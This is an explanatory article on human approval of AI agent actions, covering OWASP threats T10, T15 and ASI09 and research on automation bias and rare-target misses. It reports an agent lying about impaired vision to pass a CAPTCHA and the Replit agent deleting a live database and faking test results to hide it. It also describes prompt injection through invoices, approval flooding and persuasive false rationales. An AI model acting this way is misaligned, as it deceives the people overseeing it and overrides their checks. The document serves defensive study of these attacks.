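# Human approval of AI agent actions: how it is exploited and overloaded, and how to protect it

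## What is a person asked to do when an AI agent needs approval, and how can that go wrong?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as a command shell, an email account or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, an agent's bad step can directly delete a file or move money. Many developers therefore make their agents wait before certain actions until a person, the approver, agrees. This is usually called "human in the loop".

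Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them asked for approval during the run. They explain that developers keep using this method because users cannot list in advance every permission a task will need, as new sub-tasks turn up along the way. Fixed rules are not enough either. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the project's owner works, so the software asks the owner.

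Attackers also have an interest in the moment of approval. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists human oversight as one of the key defences against errors and manipulation. Two of its seventeen entries cover threats against the people who provide that oversight.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a clerk tells a business assistant, an agent with access to the company's mailbox and bank, to pay a supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros. The language model inside the assistant can only request the payment. As *How tool use works* explains for Anthropic's Claude models, the model emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. This request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Paying the invoice might take one call to search the mailbox,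 one to open the attachment, and one to make the payment, with the payee, account number and amount as arguments. After each result, the model chooses the next call, until it has nothing left to do.

Approval fits into the gap between the request and its execution. The software can let the mailbox search through and hold the payment. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, written for developers who build agents with the company's toolkit, breaks the process into four steps:

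1. The software records that the call needs approval, and does not run it.
2. It returns the pending call together with a saved state of the whole run.
3. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, normally by asking a person.
4. The run resumes from the saved state.

The saved state can sit in storage for as long as the decision takes, so if the clerk is at lunch the payment waits.

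Most calls never reach a person. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the developer's own checking scripts run first, then rules that deny a call outright, then rules that require asking a person. A call that another rule or setting already allows runs without a prompt. Anthropic stresses that the software, not the model, enforces all of these rules. Written instructions influence what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. An attacker who gains control of the model's behaviour can therefore make it propose any payment, but still needs the clerk to approve it, provided the approval software has no flaw of its own.

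The gap is not always there. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and they have usually finished running by the time the developer's application is notified.

An approval request, also known as a permission prompt, is the message that asks a person to approve an agent's action. The application can show at least the tool's name and arguments, such as the full command for a shell or the payee, account number and amount for a payment. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, says applications "SHOULD" show users these inputs before the call and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. This is a recommendation, and the standard doesn't prescribe a particular screen, so the application's developer decides whether the approver sees the whole account number, its last four digits or only the words "Pay supplier?"

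Anthropic lists four ways a person can respond when an agent asks to make a tool call: approve it as it stands, approve it with changed arguments, approve it and save a rule that lets matching calls skip the question next time, or reject it with a reason. The model receives the reason and may try another way, so a rejection stops only that call, and the model can soon make a different request with the same aim.

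### Single actions, whole plans and finished work

Approving each action separately is the most thorough method and the most tiring. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to a coding agent, such as to reorganise a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and outside request. Developers have responded by asking for approval at other points in the work.

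Claude Code offers several of these as modes, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source files until the user approves the plan. The user then chooses whether to check each edit or let the agent work without those checks. Another mode lets the agent freely edit files in its working folder, and the user reads the changes afterwards.

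A person may be asked to approve a single call, approve a plan, or review finished work. Approving a call covers its exact arguments, while approving a plan covers a description in words, often before the arguments exist. The plan "Find the supplier's invoice and pay it" looks reasonable, but the account number is unknown until the assistant opens the attachment. A person who reviews finished work can judge the actual result. This suits program code, because the reviewer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but it suits bank transfers badly, because the money may be gone by the time anyone looks. Even with code, the protection is incomplete, because the mode that accepts edits automatically also accepts commands that delete files inside the working folder.

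Most decisions can also be made without a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in this mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but Claude Code now does roughly that by default for many routine actions.

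### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request, its developer's rules and every document it opens as the same kind of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a web page, email or invoice in the hope that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. OWASP attributes the problem to the lack of separation between data and instructions in AI agents. Developers controlled a similar weakness in databases by strictly separating commands from untrusted input. Malwarebytes reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes prompt injection may never go away entirely, because language models have no such separation internally. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI called firm guarantees against it "challenging" and expected the work to take years.

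*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. An attack counted as a full success only if it also escaped the user's notice. Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every model. The competition shows that persistent attackers get through, but not how many of the invoices arriving in real mailboxes carry an attack.

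Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection as the leading risk for language model applications for the third year running, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting these attacks hard, so that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had taken up the method. In either case, OWASP's advice holds. It recommends designing the system on the assumption that hidden instructions will get through at some point, and limiting what the model can do when they have. Requiring a person to confirm each payment is one such limit.

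### Where a harmful request comes from

Now suppose the supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and puts the attacker's bank details into the payment, so the clerk gets a request with the right supplier and amount but the wrong account. The scenario is from OWASP, but the sum of 48,000 euros is only illustrative. In OWASP's version, the user trusts the assistant's answer and processes the transfer without knowing it is fraudulent. The attack would work just as well if the assistant had no access to the bank, because the clerk would copy the account number into the banking website by hand.

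A bad request can also arise without an attacker. The clerk might have asked the assistant only to check the invoice against the purchase order, and the assistant might propose the payment anyway because that would settle the matter. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. OWASP has an entry for agents that develop harmful strategies in pursuit of a goal "without direct malicious input", and it distinguishes them from agents that make random errors. In one of its examples, an agent needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, so it hired a person to solve it and falsely claimed to have impaired vision.

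The assistant might also make a mistake without being hijacked, such as taking the account number from an old invoice that the supplier has since replaced. Such mistakes are better documented than hijackings. In OWASP's 2026 ranking, misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on, ranks seventh overall but is among the top risks by number of incidents.

A single incident can involve both a mistake and deception. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. According to OWASP, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and then produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames, among other things, poor separation between the test system and the live one. Wang and colleagues blame settings that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. Both explanations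 concern what the agent could access, and neither requires a judgment about its intent.

An approver usually cannot tell what caused a bad payment request, because the request looks much the same whatever the cause. But mistakes are often easier to catch than attacks. If the assistant misreads one digit of an international bank account number, the number fails its checksum and the bank's software rejects it. An attacker supplies a valid account number, and may also influence how the assistant describes the payment.

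### How the clerk comes to approve the payment

The clerk could stop the fraudulent payment with one click. There are three quite different ways in which that click may never come.

In one version, the assistant is working through a month of invoices, and this is its fortieth request of the morning. The clerk compared the first ten with the company's records but now only glances at the name and the amount. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests is called approval fatigue. OWASP's entry T10 covers attackers who deliberately cause it by piling up tasks, inventing deadlines and making decisions needlessly complicated. An ordinary busy month would have the same effect. The clerk could reduce the number of requests by saving a rule that automatically approves payments to this supplier, but if the rule matches only the supplier's name, the next payment can go to any account.

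In another version, the clerk has only one request to review and plenty of time, and notices that the account number is new. The assistant explains that the supplier changed banks in the spring and cites the notice attached to the invoice as confirmation. The clerk reads the notice, finds it convincing and approves the request. Although the clerk was careful, the check failed because the request, the explanation and the notice all trace back to the attacker. OWASP's separate list of the top ten risks for agents includes this as ASI09, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises as abusing "user trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals" or to extract sensitive information.

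In the last version, the clerk approves the payment without checking it, even though there is no queue or argument. The assistant has handled this supplier's invoices correctly for a year, and the clerk has no particular reason to doubt it today. OWASP's entry T15 describes how people's trust in an agent they deal with directly makes them less sceptical. Researchers who study people and machines would call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking.

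In all of these versions, the approval request can accurately show the account that will receive the money. To notice a problem, the clerk has to compare that account number with one from a supplier record that predates the invoice, or from a call to a telephone number the company already had. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because only they can say whether an action matches what they want. That is a good reason to ask the owner of a project folder about deleting files. It is a weaker reason to ask the clerk about the invoice, because the clerk does want to pay the supplier but cannot tell from the request whose account it is.

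## What do the OWASP threat entries say?

OWASP covers attacks on the approver in two publications. Its threat guide contains T10 and T15, along with six "playbooks" of countermeasures. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list of risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. OWASP released version 1.1 of the guide alongside the list to keep the two consistent (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

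### Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10)

OWASP defines T10 as a threat to systems in which people oversee an agent and validate its decisions. The attacker aims to "exploit human cognitive limitations or compromise interaction frameworks". An interaction framework is the software between the agent and the person, such as the screen that displays an approval request. An attacker who controls that screen can interfere with approvals without tiring the reviewer.

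The guide has three scenarios for T10:

- Cognitive overload and decision bypass. This is the deliberate overload described earlier, which leads to rushed approvals.
- Human intervention interface manipulation. The attacker tampers with the layer between agent and approver, adds a false context and hides critical information. The clerk's screen might show the supplier's usual account number while the payment goes to another one.
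- Trust mechanism subversion. The attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until people no longer trust the system and are unsure how to validate its decisions. A clerk who has seen twenty false warnings may well ignore a true one.

Only the overload scenario depends on the number of requests, so sending the clerk fewer would not fix a screen that shows the wrong account.

OWASP places T10 in multi-agent systems, where many agents produce work faster than people can check it. It applies the threat to two example systems. In a home security system, attackers feed false events to the agents that watch the cameras, and the agents pass so many alerts to people that a real break-in is hard to spot. In a company's expense system, a prompt injection escalates thousands of low-priority approval requests, and reviewers approve high-impact fraudulent payments along with the rest without checking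 them.

The guide's other worked example, an office assistant connected to a user's email and files, includes T15 but not T10. The omission is strange, since a single agent can also overwhelm its user with approval requests. A company that used this example as its checklist would miss that risk.

OWASP recommends countering T10 with "adaptive trust mechanisms", which raise or lower human oversight according to risk, confidence and context. Low-risk decisions run automatically, and people handle high-risk anomalies. This would help in the expense example, because most of the requests in the flood are low-priority and would never reach a person.

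However, the same expense example shows how an attacker could defeat an adaptive system. Under T1, memory poisoning, the attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first, but it learns from them and eventually approves them as normal. A threshold that adjusts itself to past cases could drift in the same way, although OWASP does not connect the two threats. A fixed rule, such as sending every new bank account to a person, cannot drift, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

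### Human Manipulation (T15)

In T15, an attacker takes control of an agent and exploits the user's trust in it. OWASP gives two scenarios, the invoice fraud described earlier and a phishing attack. In the phishing attack, the assistant tells the user to install a security update and provides a link to a fake site. The attacker then takes over the user's account.

In both scenarios, the user carries out the harmful act and the assistant only writes text, so an approval step for tool calls would never run.

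The measures OWASP lists for T15 all apply to the agent:

- Monitor whether it keeps to its defined role.
- Restrict its tools.
- Limit its ability to print links.
- Filter manipulated responses with guardrails, a moderation service or another model.

The limit on links is the most specific of the four measures. It would stop the phishing attack as described but not the invoice fraud, because an account number is ordinary text. A second model might catch the fraud if it could compare the number with the company's supplier records, but if it received only the assistant's answer, it would have no more information than the clerk. None of the measures gives the user an independent way to check the assistant's answer.

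Some attacks on approval appear under other headings in the guide. Under T16, which covers the protocols that agents use to communicate, a malicious agent exploits missing checks in the consent process, and data is deleted without the user being asked for approval. Under T13, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges, so that fragmented approvals, each too small to look suspicious, replace one manual check. Neither attack depends on tiring or deceiving the approver.

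### Playbook 5

OWASP's Playbook 5 covers both T10 and T15. It has a proactive step for prevention, a reactive step for response and a detective step for monitoring.

The proactive step is the longest. It asks organisations to:

- use "AI trust scoring" to put the riskiest requests at the front of the queue
- approve low-risk actions automatically and keep people for high-impact ones
- limit notifications, and set frequency thresholds for notifications, requests and approvals
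- spread the work across several people, so that no one person tires
- give approvers short AI-written explanations of the agent's decisions
- require verification by two agents before an agent changes its own goals.

Most of this is sensible advice about workload, but it leaves some difficult choices to the organisation, such as what the trust score should measure. If it reflects the agent's record, the clerk's assistant would score well after a year of correct payments. The score would still be high when an invoice with hidden instructions arrived, even though prompt injection can change an agent's behaviour from one document to the next. A score based on the payment itself, including whether the account is new, would be more useful.

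Another choice, which OWASP leaves open, is how to handle requests above the frequency threshold. Suppose the limit is fifty a day and the attacker causes five hundred. If the software runs the extra requests without asking, the attacker can bypass approval. If it blocks them, the attacker can stop the department's work. Holding them in a queue is safer, but the ranking by risk has to be right, or an urgent payment will wait behind hundreds of trivial requests.

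The other playbooks also add to the approver's workload. In Playbook 3, OWASP calls for explicit user approval whenever a tool performs a financial, medical or administrative function, and for human verification before AI-generated code runs with elevated privileges. In Playbook 4, it calls for two agents or a person to validate high-risk changes to authentication. Each requirement is reasonable, but an organisation that adopts all of them will produce many of the requests that Playbook 5 is meant to limit. OWASP acknowledges this problem only in its entry on cascading hallucinations (false information that spreads from one step or agent to the next). There it recommends a second validation of AI-generated knowledge and warns that this will face the same scaling limits as T10.

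The reactive step, titled "Identify AI-Induced Human Manipulation", is to check that the agent's behaviour stays consistent with its goals and to track how often the agent tries to change those goals. Neither measure covers what the agent tells people. The same two measures appear word for word in Playbook 1, which deals with attacks on the agent's own reasoning.

The detective step has four measures:

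- Keep logs that nobody can alter.
- Watch the agent's decisions for anomalies as they happen.
- Record when people override the AI, and study the patterns.
- Flag high-risk cases in which someone first denies a request and later approves it under suspicious conditions.

The last of these could catch an agent that tries again after a rejection, but not the invoice fraud, which the clerk approves the first time. A record of overrides would also miss the fraud, because a clerk who approves everything never overrides anything. Having no rejections at all might be a warning sign, as might approvals that take two seconds each. OWASP suggests looking for "potential bias or AI misalignment" in the patterns and does not mention either sign.

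Playbook 1 also contains all four detective measures. It adds a fifth that is missing from Playbook 5 and is the most relevant to T15, which is to flag AI responses that attempt manipulation or influence people's decisions in unintended ways. Playbook 1 also includes a measure to filter manipulated responses. An organisation that wants to protect its approvers should therefore use both playbooks, although OWASP assigns T10 and T15 only to Playbook 5.

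### Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09)

Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work on the Top 10, write of ASI09 that "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". This is closer to an approval request than either of the T15 scenarios, because a person could stop the agent but lets it go ahead after reading its explanation.

According to a longer summary of the entry in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, attackers exploit users' excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explainability, which is a plausible rationale that hides what an action really does. The attacker's story about the supplier's new bank is an example of fake explainability. Emotional manipulation might be a message that the supplier will have to lay off staff unless the money arrives today.

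*Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security training provider SecureFlag, attributes the trust to anthropomorphism, people's habit of treating a confident, helpful machine like a human expert. It says that both attackers and "unsafe designs" can exploit this trust. On that reading, ASI09 also covers an assistant that mistakenly takes the account number from an old invoice and presents it confidently.

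Snyk, another security company, teaches the risk through a story about an employee called Maya and an AI system called Sentinel. Several thousand customer records leave the company's network. Investigators find no malware, stolen credentials or broken authentication, and discover that a person approved every action. Maya had come to trust Sentinel's explanations more than her own checks, and her employer had rewarded her for it. That reward matters because Playbook 5 has measures for people who have too much to approve, but none for people whose managers praise them for approving quickly.

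PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* adds opaque reasoning, missing confirmation steps and previews with side effects to the list of problems. A preview with side effects is a serious flaw in an approval system, because something happens while the person is still deciding. PointGuard AI, which sells approval software, lists these defences:

- explicit human confirmation
- audit logs that nobody can change
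- content provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from
- plan-divergence detection, which compares what the agent does with what it planned to do
- visual cues that make high-impact actions look different from routine ones.

Explicit confirmation fixes a missing confirmation step, but it does little for a clerk who believes the explanation and will therefore confirm. Plan-divergence detection would catch an assistant that pays an invoice the clerk only asked it to check. It would probably miss the fraud, because the assistant follows the plan to find the invoice and pay it. Content provenance looks more promising because it could show the clerk the key fact, that the account number came from an email attachment and not from the company's supplier records.

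### How the entries compare

| Entry | Whom the attacker exploits | Means | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T10 | People who oversee agents and validate their decisions | Floods of requests, false deadlines, tampered screens, loss of trust | Automate low-risk decisions, rank requests by risk, limit their number |
| T15 | People who rely on an agent's answers | False information or links from an agent under the attacker's control | Restrict tools and links, filter responses, monitor behaviour |
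| ASI09 | People who approve actions on an agent's advice | Persuasive explanations, false rationales, emotional pressure | Confirmation, provenance, plan checks and visual cues, as PointGuard AI lists them |

ASI09 barely covers the flooding described in T10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention only explanations, and Palo Alto Networks' definition doesn't mention the number of requests. *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, by the security auditing firm Zealynx, does list confirmation fatigue, along with anthropomorphism and authority bias, the tendency to defer to whoever sounds like an expert. Zealynx also says that ASI09 is the only item in the Top 10 that treats the human as the target. If that is right, a company that works from the Top 10 alone could deal carefully with persuasive agents but never check how many requests its staff answer in a day.

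OWASP still lists T10 in version 1.1 of the guide, and Sotiropoulos included "Scaling Human Oversight" among the new risks of agentic AI in a slide presentation hosted on the website of NIST, the US standards institute. For anyone planning an approval process, T10 and ASI09 are best read together, because the remedies for one can make the other worse. Fewer, longer requests reduce fatigue, but they give an agent more space to persuade the reviewer.

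### Explanations as remedy and as threat

OWASP's guidance conflicts most clearly on AI-written explanations. Playbook 5 recommends giving people "clear, concise AI decision explanations" so that they can make faster, better-informed decisions, but ASI09 describes attacks that use such explanations to mislead them. A reviewer cannot tell a helpful summary from a harmful one by its style, since both are short, fluent and confidently worded.

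The source of the summary's facts matters more. If the assistant that read the attacker's invoice also writes the summary, the summary will repeat the attacker's claims to the clerk. A separate model might do better, but if it reads the same invoice, it can end up following the same instructions. OWASP does not specify which model should write the summary or what that model may read.

It does suggest that "mechanistic explainability", which tries to explain a model's output from the computations inside the model, could help to produce explanations on a large scale. People would then not have to rely on the model's own account. This might expose an assistant that was hiding its reasons, but it would be less useful if the assistant had been fooled. A faithful explanation would then show that the assistant proposed the payment based on the claim that the supplier had changed banks, and the clerk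 would still not know whose account it was.

### Evidence and other taxonomies

Playbook 5 has only one reference, a paper on mechanistic explainability. OWASP cites no study of people making approval decisions to support its advice on limiting notifications, sharing work or providing summaries, and the entries for T10 and T15 have no references. The advice may still be right, and much of it is common practice in security work, but it rests on the judgment of experienced practitioners. OWASP gives no figures for how much any measure improves a person's chance of catching a harmful request.

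The record of incidents is also thin. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but they name an example for only six of them, and ASI09 is not among the six. OWASP's *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, a table of reported cases, includes two from early 2025 with the ASI09 label. In one, developers trusted manipulated suggestions from the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which put backdoors into software. This comes fairly close to a failed approval. In the other, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator followed instructions hidden in web content and exposed users' private data. That case also carries six other labels, and its summary does not mention the agent persuading anyone.

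A contributor has proposed adding the Freysa case, which hardly fits ASI09 because a person deceived an agent, while ASI09 is about agents deceiving people. Freysa was an agent in a public game, with a rule never to approve outgoing transfers of its cryptocurrency. After 481 failed attempts by players, one player convinced the agent that its transfer tool was for incoming money, and it paid out about $47,000.

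Similar entries in other taxonomies would add little support for OWASP's, because the organisations borrow from one another. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's list of agentic failure modes refers to the OWASP guide, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. OWASP also drew on work by NIST, academic researchers and security vendors, and it directs readers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for threats that are not specific to agents.

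## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

The clerk in the invoice example could open the supplier record and compare the account numbers, but after a year of correct payments may well not bother. Most experiments on this behaviour are older than AI agents. Psychologists have measured how well pilots, radiologists, baggage screeners and ordinary computer users carry out checks that rarely turn anything up. The results point to four causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

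### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid are prone to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a clerk who relies on the assistant to point out changed account numbers may miss one because the assistant did not mention it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A clerk who pays the attacker's account on the assistant's advice makes this kind of error.

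*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, that measured both. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

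Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, people were more accurate overall with the aid. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would be right to introduce such an aid, but would not notice that the remaining errors had moved to the cases the aid got wrong. An attacker can choose some of the cases that an AI agent gets wrong.

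People can leave the checking to a machine even when they know it makes mistakes. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In a further experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs:

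- Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. The second student had multiplication problems to do as well, so this was a test of a busy colleague, not of an idle one.
- Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect.
- Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference. They followed 3.31 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training.
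- Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, did help. Students who had this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions. They missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

The failure of the word "Verify" suggests that a line such as "Please review carefully before approving" won't do much on an approval screen either. The result for pairs also raises a doubt about OWASP's advice to spread approvals across several people. Spreading them may leave each person less tired, but a second approver adds little if they assume that the first has checked.

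*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Skitka's figures fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "stop completely", because even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training is worth having, but an organisation cannot rely on it alone.

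A more recent trial found much the same with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but were free to ignore them and use their usual references instead. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors with the sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

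The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows the harm from bad advice but can't tell us whether the doctors would have done better alone. The error rate, one case in two, was also far higher than an approver would normally see. If anything, this should have made the errors easier to notice, because a doctor who catches one has good reason to check the next case more carefully.

### Complacency when nothing changes

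Automation bias shows up in single decisions. Complacency, a closely related problem, develops over time as the person monitoring a machine watches it less and less closely.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

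After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Whether their system was good or poor, people in the constant condition never saw its reliability change, so they had no reason to look again.

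People caught the system's failures very efficiently when monitoring it was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise found across the later research that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Most people who approve an agent's actions are in the unfavourable situation. The clerk delegates invoices to do other work, and a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. An approval request then interrupts work that the person cares about more. The assistant's year of correct payments also resembles the constant condition, because the clerk has never seen the assistant perform badly.

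It would be hard to copy the varying condition in an office, because nobody would deliberately make a payment assistant less reliable at times to keep the clerk alert. Setting aside time for approvals is more practical. A clerk who reviews them for twenty minutes at the end of the day, with no other work, is closer to the condition in which people did well than one who is interrupted twenty times for a minute each.

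### Rare targets

Suppose the clerk has no other work and is paying full attention. Harmful requests may still get through simply because they are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed far more targets when fewer of the images contained one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 people, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

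Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied the question in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of the mammograms in that workload showed cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, so half of the mammograms they saw showed cancer.

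| Search | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, baggage-like images | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no chance to correct | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with a correction key | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work, and all six readers in the later session found seven of these. The comparison is imperfect because the low rate came from the clinic and the high rate from a laboratory. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what seemed to be real patients, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the misses.

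Approvers may miss a larger share of harmful requests as those requests become rarer, even when the rate is already far below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Nobody knows what share of the requests a typical approver sees are harmful, but for most people it is probably closer to 0.15% than to 1%.

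Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff thought that most of their participants had seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, and those who were allowed to correct their answers often did. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, because radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an image and an earlier study had found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. The hospital experiment suggests that rarity does play a part. Both findings can be true, because the earlier study measured how well radiologists could separate diseased from healthy cases, and that ability can stay the same while they become less willing to call a doubtful case positive.

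*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a yes-or-no decision. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying a target is present. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "no" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity hardly changed. This figure is probably too high, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

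For an approver, the criterion is how suspicious a request must look before it gets a closer check. A month without a bad request raises this criterion. The clerk can still recognise a suspicious account number but needs a stronger reason to stop and check it. If that is what happens, teaching people to recognise fraud will help less than one might hope, because their ability to recognise it has not declined.

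Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Each confirmed "nothing there" answer reminds people that targets are rare. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. But they do get a weak form of feedback, since each approved payment that causes no complaint looks like a correct decision.

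Researchers have tried many remedies, with little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, or filming them while they searched.

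One remedy they describe, which worked completely, was to ask people to pick the item that looked most like a target instead of asking whether a target was present. The drawback is that people then pick something every time, even when there is nothing to find. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses came back. An approver could still use the idea where some false alarms are acceptable. Asking the clerk which three of today's forty payments look oddest, and then telephoning those three suppliers, avoids the yes-or-no question.

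In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues spread 50 extra searches with known targets among 250 ordinary ones. People then missed fewer targets in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and a company could send its approvers harmless test requests that look fraudulent. But in the experiments, people who had to look for both a T and an O improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the tests, because their eyes went to shapes that resembled it. Test requests with altered bank details might make the clerk better at spotting such changes but no better at spotting an email that leaks the customer list.

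Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) linked missed targets to moments when participants' minds had wandered. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivated people missed fewer rare targets. False feedback also helped, but an employer who lied to approvers about their mistakes would soon lose their trust.

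### Habituation to dialogs

In habituation, a person responds less and less to something that keeps appearing. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it concerns the message itself. A person who has seen the same dialog box a hundred times may not read it at all, and so may have no evidence to weigh.

Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply on the second viewing and declined further after that. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held people's attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Reduced visual processing in a scanner does not establish that people would make a worse decision about a real payment.

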